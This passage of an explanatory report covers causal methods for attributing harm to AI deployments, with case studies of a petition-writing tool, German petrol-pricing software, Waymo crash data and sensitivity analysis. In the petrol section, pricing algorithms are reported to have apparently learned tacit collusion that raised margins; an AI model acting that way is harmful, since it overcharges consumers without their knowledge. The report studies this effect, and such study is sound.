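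The weak point is the assumption that the software affects missed diagnoses only through the tool. A better record system might prevent some even without the tool, for example by showing doctors old test results, and the analyst can't rule this out from the data. The instrument also doesn't correct for uneven reporting. The same calculation gives 0.10 points, as DML did, when it uses reported misses instead of complete records.

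Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a numerical cut-off. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on its own about loan applications up to $10,000 and has an employee review anything larger. People who ask for $9,900 and $10,100 should be similar. If the bank wrongly refuses 5% of applications just under the limit and 3% of those just over it, the lack of review probably accounts for the difference.

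This requires that nothing else changes at $10,000 and that applicants don't choose which side of the limit they fall on. Someone who has heard about the limit might ask for $9,900 to avoid a human reviewer. The result also applies only near the limit, so it could be quite wrong for a loan of $1,000. Most of the data also go unused, which is a problem when harms are rare. If 2% of the 200,000 visits in the hospital example fell close to a cut-off, they would include only about 56 missed diagnoses.

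### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can make all of these designs more precise, and sometimes more believable. Suppose severe cases become 10% harder to diagnose everywhere while mild ones stay the same. Even if no hospital had adopted the AI tool, misses would rise by 9% in the adopting hospitals and 6% in the comparison hospitals, which see fewer severe patients. The overall trends would differ, but they would still be parallel among patients of similar severity. Double machine learning can compare changes between similar patients even when similarity depends on hundreds of covariates, and Chernozhukov and colleagues also derived versions of it for instrumental variables.

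An algorithm cannot create a comparison between hospitals with and without the triage tool. If every hospital had introduced the tool on the same day, a better prediction method would only describe more accurately what happened afterward. An algorithm also cannot establish that record software affects diagnoses only through the tool.

### A proposal for incident databases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying three of these designs to AI incident data. They want to know how much more often failures lead to harm when an organisation gives its AI system more authority. They split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

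expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, and P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The formula separates a model's accuracy from the safeguards around it, which is useful because a hospital can add a human check without retraining the model.

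To estimate the effect of automation, they suggest an instrument Z, with covariates X, and two regressions:

A = α₀ + α₁Z + α₂X + ε

H = β₀ + β₁Â + β₂X + ν

The first stage predicts each deployment's automation level from the instrument, and the second uses that prediction, Â, to explain harm. The candidate instruments are the arrival of a cloud machine-learning service in a jurisdiction, rules that require automation for certain decisions, and sudden changes in the cost of switching systems. The arrival of a cloud service would probably also bring new kinds of business and more technology journalism, so it could affect recorded harms in ways other than through automation.

 

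For difference-in-differences, they point to jurisdictions that required human oversight at different times:

H = β₀ + β₁(Treat × Post) + γ + δ + ε

Here Treat marks the jurisdictions that changed their rules, Post marks the period after the change, and γ and δ absorb fixed differences between jurisdictions and between periods. For regression discontinuity, they suggest using rules that require human review above a certain risk score or transaction value, as at the bank. They also suggest the EU AI Act's tiers of oversight, but this is less convincing because the Act defines its high-risk category largely by a system's purpose, so there is no score that could place two systems just either side of a cutoff.

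All of this is a plan. Srivastava and Sah estimate no effects and leave the empirical work to others, who would need:

- more than 500 incidents from several industries, at least 75 of them with low automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in risk
- automation levels that experts have coded with high agreement (above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect)
- losses in numbers, on a scale that allows comparison between industries
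- denominators, meaning the population of deployments from which the incidents came.

Whether the plan can work depends on the last item. If a sample contains only harms, H equals 1 in every row, so both regressions for H would give β₁ = 0 regardless of the true effect. A database that also contains near misses has some variation in H, but comparing harms with near misses introduces collider bias because people report them for different reasons.

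Incident records alone can't show whether automation raises risk, because the incident rate also depends on the number of deployments. Suppose a researcher collects 425 incidents with high automation and 75 with low automation. If they came from 4,250 and 750 deployments respectively, the rate is 10% in both groups and automation makes no difference. If the 75 low-automation incidents came from 2,250 deployments instead, their rate is 3.3% and high automation triples the risk.

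Even a count of deployments would be a crude denominator, since one chatbot may hold a million conversations while another holds ten. Srivastava and Sah also acknowledge uneven reporting in the AI Incident Database. They recommend obtaining audit data from the organisations that deploy AI, which is probably the paper's best advice.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure leads to harm, then solve for P(F), the probability of failure per software deployment, and get about 0.98. But the formula describes an average over many deployments, and their calculation leaves out every update that Knight installed without trouble. Their estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by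 83% also depends on an assumed probability of 0.15.

### An AI writing tool on a petition website

Completed studies of real rollouts have used other data. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the comparison group. It compared 42,111 petitions from those eleven weeks with 237,020 from the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool, and left out the 26 weeks of testing.

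Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer (95% confidence interval 47 to 60), an increase of 49%. It raised the reading level by one and a half school grades and made petitions 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters also judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days, however, fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. A large improvement is unlikely, but the "not Outcomes" in the paper's title is a little strong because a large decline is still possible. Only about 35% of petitions ever get a comment, so a fall of 6.4 points would be a loss of nearly a fifth.

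These figures measure the effect of access to the tool, because Corpus and colleagues couldn't reliably identify who had used it. They estimate that just over half of petitions written with access were AI-generated. If access affected only those petitions, the effect on them could be nearly twice as large.

Style and outcomes had followed parallel trends before the launch, which supports the comparison. Relying on Australia as the only comparison country is still a risk. It held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the study, and a surge of political interest there could have made the other countries look worse. Corpus and colleagues reduced this concern by finding consistent results with a synthetic control that also drew on New Zealand and India.

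The parallel-trends assumption failed for the number of people writing petitions, so for that question Corpus and colleagues replaced difference-in-differences with a forecasting model trained on earlier data from all the countries. The actual number of writers was about 354 below the forecast's central estimate and within its range, with an interval from 2,167 below to 1,263 above. This is a good use of a flexible model, although a forecast cannot separate the tool's effect from anything else new that autumn.

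Their analysis of people who wrote more than one petition shows why a comparison group matters. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25% among writers who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, and by about 17% among those who had no access either time. Corpus and colleagues emphasise that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so these figures are weak evidence that the tool made matters worse.

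### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Older research deals with a clearer harm, higher prices. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. Economists worried that competing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed.

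Stations didn't announce that they had bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the procedure in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the researchers looked for the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: how often the station changed prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

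Well-managed stations might both adopt software and earn higher margins, so the study used an instrument, the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption easier through training or subsidies, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. The study estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted, and did not rise if only some did.

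A brand that pays for new software might change its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, which would violate the instrument's key assumption. This is less of a concern because stations with no local competitor saw no increase in margins, and a general change in a brand's policy would probably have affected them too. In a January 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues also used local broadband quality as an instrument and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

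The inferred adoption dates are a bigger weakness. A manager who just started watching rivals more closely could look like an adopter. The estimates also changed between versions. Assad's 2020 draft gave an increase of 9% overall and 28% where both of two stations adopted. The 2021 draft, which used three habits and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, gave 9% and 38%. The direction never changed, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) still cites the 2024 paper for the old 28% figure.

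According to the 2021 draft, margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues think the algorithms needed that time to learn that undercutting a rival isn't profitable. An analyst with eleven weeks of data, as in the petition study, would have concluded that the software was harmless.

Neither study relied on people reporting harms. Change.org displays comments the same way whether or not AI wrote the petition, and German law requires petrol stations to report every price change, whether a person or an algorithm set the price. The petrol data covered 16,027 stations at one-minute intervals, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023). An incident database would have been nearly useless for studying petrol prices, because a driver who pays a few cents too much per litre has no way of knowing it.

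### Does the result apply anywhere else?

Later research suggests that the effect of pricing software depends heavily on the product and the market. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers who adopted automatic repricing tools at first cut their prices by 17%. Some tools then began to raise prices regularly to prompt rivals to follow, and in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11%. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants in an experiment choose whether to use an algorithm, and found only limited evidence that it helped them collude.

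Manne, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *ICLE Comments on Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, argue that pricing algorithms amplify a market's existing character rather than create new dynamics. The petrol results fit that description, but this doesn't rule out a causal claim. If margins without the software would have been lower by 40% of their old level, the software caused the increase, even if it could only do so in a market with few competitors.

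The petrol study can't assign the harm to a particular product, because Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used. Its estimates also predate a rule, in force since 1 April 2026, that lets German stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) finds that this rule increased petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre.

AI systems change faster than fuel regulations, so a sound estimate for one version may soon be out of date. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) try to reuse a randomised trial of an old model to learn about a new one. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They then check what the new model would have predicted for each patient in the old trial,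 which gives a range for its effect. They have tested the method only on partly simulated data. It works best when researchers can establish the correct diagnosis for everyone in the trial, which for a triage tool would mean finding the missed diagnoses that nobody reported.

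## What have vehicle crash reports allowed researchers to conclude?

Automated driving has the incident records that come closest to supporting an attribution of harm. US companies must report crashes whether or not a journalist hears of them, each crash happens at a definite time and place, and at least one large operator publishes the miles its cars drive. Police also record crashes between human drivers, so researchers have the comparison group that AI incident databases leave out.

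### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The order applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving under certain conditions. It also covers driver-assistance systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

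At first, operators of automated driving systems had to report any physical contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. A car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund.) The thresholds have been higher since 16 June 2025, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains:

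| Report due | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | The same, except for towing |
| Monthly | Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |

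This change makes any trend that spans it harder to interpret. Companies stopped having to report many minor crashes in June 2025, which could explain part of the fall in crashes per million miles that Mengesha and colleagues calculated for that year. The types of crash in the data also changed. NHTSA meant the $1,000 limit to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, so the share of reports in which the automated car hit something should have risen that June even if driving did not change.

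NHTSA last obtained three-year approval for the reports in March 2023. In May 2026 it asked the White House budget office to reinstate that approval for another three years, and it plans to write the order into permanent regulations. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

### Why the reports cannot rank manufacturers

When NHTSA published the first reports in June 2022, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". One reason is that some cars automatically send data to their manufacturer after a crash and others don't. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) points out that a company with good data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

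A company without such links often depends on its customers, who may complain late, forget to mention that the system was on, or never get in touch. By mid-May 2022, 12 companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla, Honda and Subaru reported the most, but it isn't possible to tell from the counts how much of that was due to better information.

Companies can miss even fatal crashes. Ford collected data on how drivers used BlueCruise, but hadn't designed the system to transmit information about crashes. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The order requires a company to report only crashes it has received notice of, so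 a manufacturer that collects less information has less to report.

The other reason is missing mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far they travel. Comparisons of driverless cars have the same problem. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that people would typically report to the police, and Cruise's had 41. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and didn't publish comparable mileage, so these counts can't show whose cars were safer.

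In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its fleet's monthly mileage by location in a standard form. NHTSA declined in May. It said the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency can demand mileage during an investigation.

That is a reasonable position for an agency looking for defects, because a single crash can reveal one. But outside researchers must then rely on companies to volunteer their mileage, and a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to do so. Waymo's good results therefore can't be extended to its competitors.

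### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

The most detailed independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a human was driving. They also excluded two that had no usable description, leaving 736.

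The researchers read the companies' descriptions of all 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%), including 64 involving Waymo.

That judgement reverses the result. Without it, the sample contains 372 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the relative risk would be 1.8 and Waymo's cars would look almost twice as dangerous. With only the 64 comparable crashes, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million miles and the relative risk is 0.32, which means its cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

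Unequal reporting produced the false result of 1.8, as it did the 3.0 in the hospital's reports. Waymo had to report nearly every bump, whereas people often don't report a crash, for example to keep their insurance premiums down. Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries and at least 60% of those with only property damage go unreported to the police. If Waymo reports everything, the reporting ratio is about 1.5 for injury crashes (1 / 0.68) and at least 2.5 for property damage (1 / 0.4). Expensive sensors add to the bias, because a slight knock to one can push the damage from a crash over a $1,000 threshold.

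Comparing a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes can also make automated cars look worse. Waymo notes that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the rate of 1.9 crashes would inflate the relative risk by about three-quarters. Abraham and colleagues compared 1.67 incidents per million automated miles in the AI Incident Database with a human rate of about 2.1, which counts crashes rather than vehicles. They urge caution for other reasons, including that the database contains near misses and incidents from outside California, the only state whose miles they counted.

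Severe outcomes avoid much of this trouble. Waymo (2025) began to focus its public safety page on them in June 2025, and the latest figures there cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026:

| Study and outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at human rates | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
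| Teoh and colleagues, injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo, any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The counts for Waymo's own study are calculated from its published reductions. Their intervals are approximate and cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, because the human crash rate is treated as exactly known.

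Airbag deployment is a useful outcome because nobody has to judge how bad the damage was, and a crash that sets off an airbag is harder to leave unreported than one that scratches a bumper. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for unreported airbag crashes because no estimate of their number exists. If some go unreported, the true reduction is larger than 82%.

For injuries, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers over the same distance would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the correction comes from national data and may not fit these cities.

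Teoh and colleagues instead left the human figures unadjusted and removed minor crashes from Waymo's. Their injury rates are less than half the other study's for both Waymo (0.28 per million miles against 0.67) and human drivers (1.49 against 3.77), yet the relative risks are almost identical. This agreement is better evidence than either study alone, although both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

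### How well does the police-reporting test work?

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against a federal data field showing whether the police were involved. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". The researchers infer that they probably counted too many crashes, which would make their estimate cautious.

The numbers don't support that inference. Sixteen percent of the "no" group is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 counted. If the same shortfall applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the relative risk would rise from 0.32 to about 0.36. Police may have attended some of these crashes only because the car had no driver, so the true correction could be smaller.

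In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a similar problem after giving a language model written rules for the same judgement. Of 512 crashes with a police agency listed in the data, the model labelled 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the company's description didn't mention the police. The model also recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, according to the structured data. Jang attributes this to how companies frame their own accounts. Human readers may be less easily misled, but Teoh and colleagues had to work from the same kind of text.

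### Location, roads and other confounders

Waymo chooses where its cars operate, so location is an obvious confounder. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with human drivers across whole urban areas. Their estimate of a 68% lower crash rate pools several cities, and Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently between those cities. This difference has little effect on the estimate. If human drivers had divided their miles as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes instead of 203, and Waymo's relative risk would be 0.33 instead of 0.32.

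Location within a city matters much more. Waymo drives mostly in San Francisco, but the urban area in the IIHS study also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If 20% of their driving is downtown, their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 4.8.

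In San Francisco, the injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's analysis and about 1.3 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap, and most of the rest is probably because one rate covers dense streets and the other covers a whole region. This may also be why Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but this figure is based on two crashes.

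Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. Waymo also compares its cars with a human benchmark that excludes freeways. Neither comparison shows how the cars would perform at freeway speeds, or in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

Other confounders remain, such as time of day. About 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo's cars might drive more at night or be worse at it. Only mileage by time of day could distinguish these explanations, but the official figures for human drivers are annual averages.

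Waymo's cars are also newer than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with the latest human-driven cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern equipment explains little of the difference. Insurance claims also don't depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

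None of these results required double machine learning, and researchers had little data suited to it. The method could adjust for the hour, the weather and the driver's age if researchers had records of individual trips, including those without a crash. For human drivers, they have only mileage totals by area and type of road.

The human benchmark also includes people who drive drunk or distracted. This is the right counterfactual for judging the effect of replacing ordinary driving with Waymo, but Teoh and colleagues emphasise that beating that average doesn't make a car safe. Robotaxis also add miles by driving empty between passengers, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. At a relative risk of 0.32, total crashes would still fall unless Waymo drove more than about three miles for every human-driven mile it replaced.

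### What a sample of crashes alone can show

Most companies don't publish mileage, so some researchers study only the crashes. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 involving human-driven vehicles in California, matching them on conditions. Jang reports that the study found automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning.

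Every vehicle in such a sample has crashed, unlike in a case-control study that includes people who weren't harmed. The odds ratio for dusk therefore combines two quantities:

odds ratio = (relative risk at dusk / relative risk at other times) × (odds that an automated mile is at dusk / odds that a human mile is at dusk)

If automated cars did 37% of their driving at dawn or dusk and human drivers did 10%, the odds ratio for crashes at those times would be about 5.25 even if both were equally safe at every hour. If both drove the same hours, an odds ratio of 5.25 would mean that automated cars compared less well with human drivers at dawn or dusk than at other times, but they could still be safer. For example, a relative crash risk of 0.525 at dawn or dusk and 0.1 at other times would give an odds ratio of exactly 5.25.

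Jang's study covers every company that files reports, but it makes more modest claims because it tests only whether automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars are safer overall, and disproportionality analysis of drug reports has a similar limitation.

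Researchers can learn slightly more from a sample of crashes if they also assume that the cars struck from behind are a random sample of traffic, since the car in front is often there by chance. This method is called quasi-induced exposure. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

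The IIHS study provides a rough check because it reports both crash types and mileage. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and other vehicles struck them 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they struck others 91% less often than human drivers did, a relative risk of 0.09. The two figures differ because other vehicles also hit Waymo's cars about 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, though this could be chance given so few crashes. The struck cars may not be a random sample, in which case the ratio understates Waymo's advantage.

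Jang also shows that automation can change what an outcome such as a tow indicates. When a crash counted as serious if any vehicle was towed, serious reversing crashes looked 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. But companies often tow their own cars after trivial damage because the cars can't continue without a working sensor. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

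Comparing injuries raises a similar problem, because some driverless cars are empty and have no occupants to injure. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's study, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about two-fifths of the gap.

### Driver assistance

Researchers can conclude much less from crash reports about driver assistance, because drivers decide when to turn it on. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on city streets, whether or not they use the system. If 90% of assisted miles and 40% of unassisted miles are on freeways, there will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with the system and 2.8 without it. The system will appear to prevent more than half of crashes even though it has no effect.

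Mileage data by road type would fix the problem in this example, but drivers may also turn the system on when traffic is light or because they are tired. A fair comparison would require knowing what the same driver would have done on the same road without the system. The system can also change how people drive. IIHS warns that supervising it is monotonous and that many people trust it too much.

Gaps in reporting are also harder to correct for privately owned cars than for robotaxis, because a robotaxi company monitors its own fleet, whereas the manufacturer of a private car may never hear of a crash. The data may not improve, either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, says a common form of driver assistance was available in about half of new US vehicles in the 2025 model year. It wants NHTSA to stop requiring crash reports for such systems. NHTSA refused,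 saying the reports had already informed numerous investigations.

### What chatbots and decision systems lack

Robotaxis have sensors that detect a collision immediately, and their operators must report it. A chatbot provider has no equivalent way to learn that a user later harmed themselves, and a bank's loan software can't detect that it wrongly refused a reliable borrower, so reporting laws alone can't ensure that these harms are recorded.

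Robotaxis also have a fairly clear alternative in human drivers, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades. Nobody keeps comparable records of what happens when suicidal people confide in a friend or search the web instead of using a chatbot. Miles are also a better measure of exposure than conversations, because a thousand chats about recipes carry almost none of the risk of one about suicide.

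A hospital triage tool falls in between, because the hospital can count its visits but would need an audit to find the missed diagnoses. The hospital would also need more accurate data than the traffic researchers had. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's relative risk rises from 0.18 to 0.26, which doesn't change the conclusion. An error of the same proportion would move the triage tool's relative risk from 1.2 to 1.8 or 0.8.

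## How strong must hidden confounding or uneven reporting be to overturn a result?

An error that barely changes the result for Waymo could reverse the result for the hospital's triage tool. Analysts can measure this difference in two ways. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how strong hidden confounding or uneven reporting would have to be to explain away a result. In partial identification, they drop the assumptions they can't defend and report every value of the effect still consistent with the data.

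### The E-value

Sensitivity analysis owes much to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that a hidden trait could fully explain an observed relative risk only if the trait was at least that many times more common among smokers. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended this to hidden confounders of any kind and number. If the confounder is at most *a* times as common among exposed people as among others, and multiplies the risk of harm by at most *b*, then:

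observed relative risk / true relative risk ≤ a × b / (a + b − 1)

Setting *a* equal to *b* and the true relative risk to 1 gives a single number, now known as the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity, so the analyst has only the crude relative risk of 1.96. The E-value is 1.96 + √(1.96 × 0.96), or about 3.3. A hidden condition could account for the whole result if it were 3.3 times as common among the tool's patients and multiplied the risk of a missed diagnosis by 3.3, but not if both numbers were smaller.

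The hidden condition in this example is severe illness, which is 2.33 times as common among the tool's patients (70% against 30%) and multiplies the risk by 4. The formula then limits the bias to a factor of 1.75, so the true relative risk must be at least 1.96 / 1.75 = 1.12, which is consistent with the true value of 1.2. Severe illness would have had to multiply the risk by about 7 to explain away the entire crude result. The limit is sometimes more cautious than necessary, and *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2024) describes tighter ones that use the same inputs.

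The E-value is less reassuring for the correct estimate. A relative risk of 1.2 has an E-value of only 1.7, and the lower confidence limit for severe patients, 1.09, has an E-value of 1.4. An experienced nurse's impression that a patient "looks grey" could easily be that strong a confounder. The analyst inverts a relative risk below 1 before calculating its E-value, so Waymo's 0.32 for police-reportable crashes has an E-value of 5.7. It is harder to think of a driving condition that differs that much between Waymo and human drivers and affects crash risk that strongly.

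There is no cut-off above which an E-value is safe. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, warn that when several important confounders are missing, even a large E-value is little evidence of causation. If three or four are missing, they think the data probably can't answer the question. A chatbot provider that studies self-harm without knowing its users' past suicide attempts, psychiatric history or family circumstances is close to this situation.

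Researchers also misuse E-values. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a review of 87 articles that reported E-values, 33 of which gave one only for the main estimate, not for the confidence interval. Among the studies that called hidden confounding unlikely to matter, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the interval, which means the interval was consistent with no effect even before accounting for hidden confounding.

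### How much would the missing variable explain?

The E-value applies to relative risks. For double machine learning (DML), which usually estimates a difference in risk, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived an exact formula for the bias from a missing variable:

size of bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y depends on how much of the unexplained variation in harm the missing variable would explain. C_D depends on how much the variable would change the weights that DML uses to balance people with and without the deployment. In the partially linear model, C_D² is R / (1 − R), where R is the share of the remaining variation in tool use that the variable would explain. ρ is the correlation between the resulting errors in the outcome and in the weights. The analyst can estimate the scale S from the data but has to judge the other three.

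Here is the calculation for a hospital that never recorded severity:

| Factor | What severity does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C_Y | Explains 0.41% of the remaining variation in missed diagnoses | √0.0041 = 0.064 |
| C_D | Explains 16% of the variation in tool use | √(0.16 / 0.84) = 0.436 |
| \|ρ\| | The two errors line up perfectly | 1 |
| S | Calculated from the data | 0.235 |
| Bias | Product of the four | 0.0066, or 0.66 percentage points |

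Subtracting 0.66 from the crude difference of 0.91 points gives the true average effect, 0.25.

In the first row, severity explains less than 0.5% of the variation in missed diagnoses, yet omitting it more than triples the estimate. Even the best predictor can explain only a little of the variation in an outcome that is rare and mostly unpredictable. Analysts who study rare harms could therefore be badly wrong to dismiss a hidden variable because it would explain only 1% of the variation.

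Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend reporting a "robustness value", the smallest share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. Ignoring sampling error, this value is about 3.8% for the hospital's crude estimate and 1% after adjustment for severity.

Chernozhukov and colleagues' example is the effect of eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, on a household's savings. DML estimated the effect at about $9,000, with a robustness value of 5.4% after allowing for sampling error. Employers who offer these plans often add money of their own, which could bias the estimate. The researchers reasoned that such differences between firms might explain 4% of the remaining variation in savings and about 3% in eligibility. The bias could then reach $4,196, which would still leave a lower confidence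 limit of $2,497.

### Comparing the hidden variable with measured ones

Few people have intuitions about shares of residual variation, so analysts often compare a hidden confounder with a measured covariate. In the pension study, a hidden feature of employers as strong as household income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not have. Chernozhukov and colleagues reasonably argue that no such feature is likely to matter as much as income when people choose a job.

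The hospital's result is more fragile. Suppose the analyst has adjusted for severity but not for the nurse's impression of the patient. If that impression explained as much of the remaining variation as severity did, the bias could be 0.72 points, almost three times the estimated effect. If it explained a quarter as much, the bias could be 0.17 points, leaving an effect of at least 0.08. But 0.17 is more than the lower end of the original confidence interval, 0.14, so even this weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no harm.

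*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recommends benchmarking when the hidden factor's influence doesn't exceed the measured one's, but the data can't show whether that condition holds. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) adds that informal benchmarking can understate the bias even when the researcher is right about the relative strength of the two factors.

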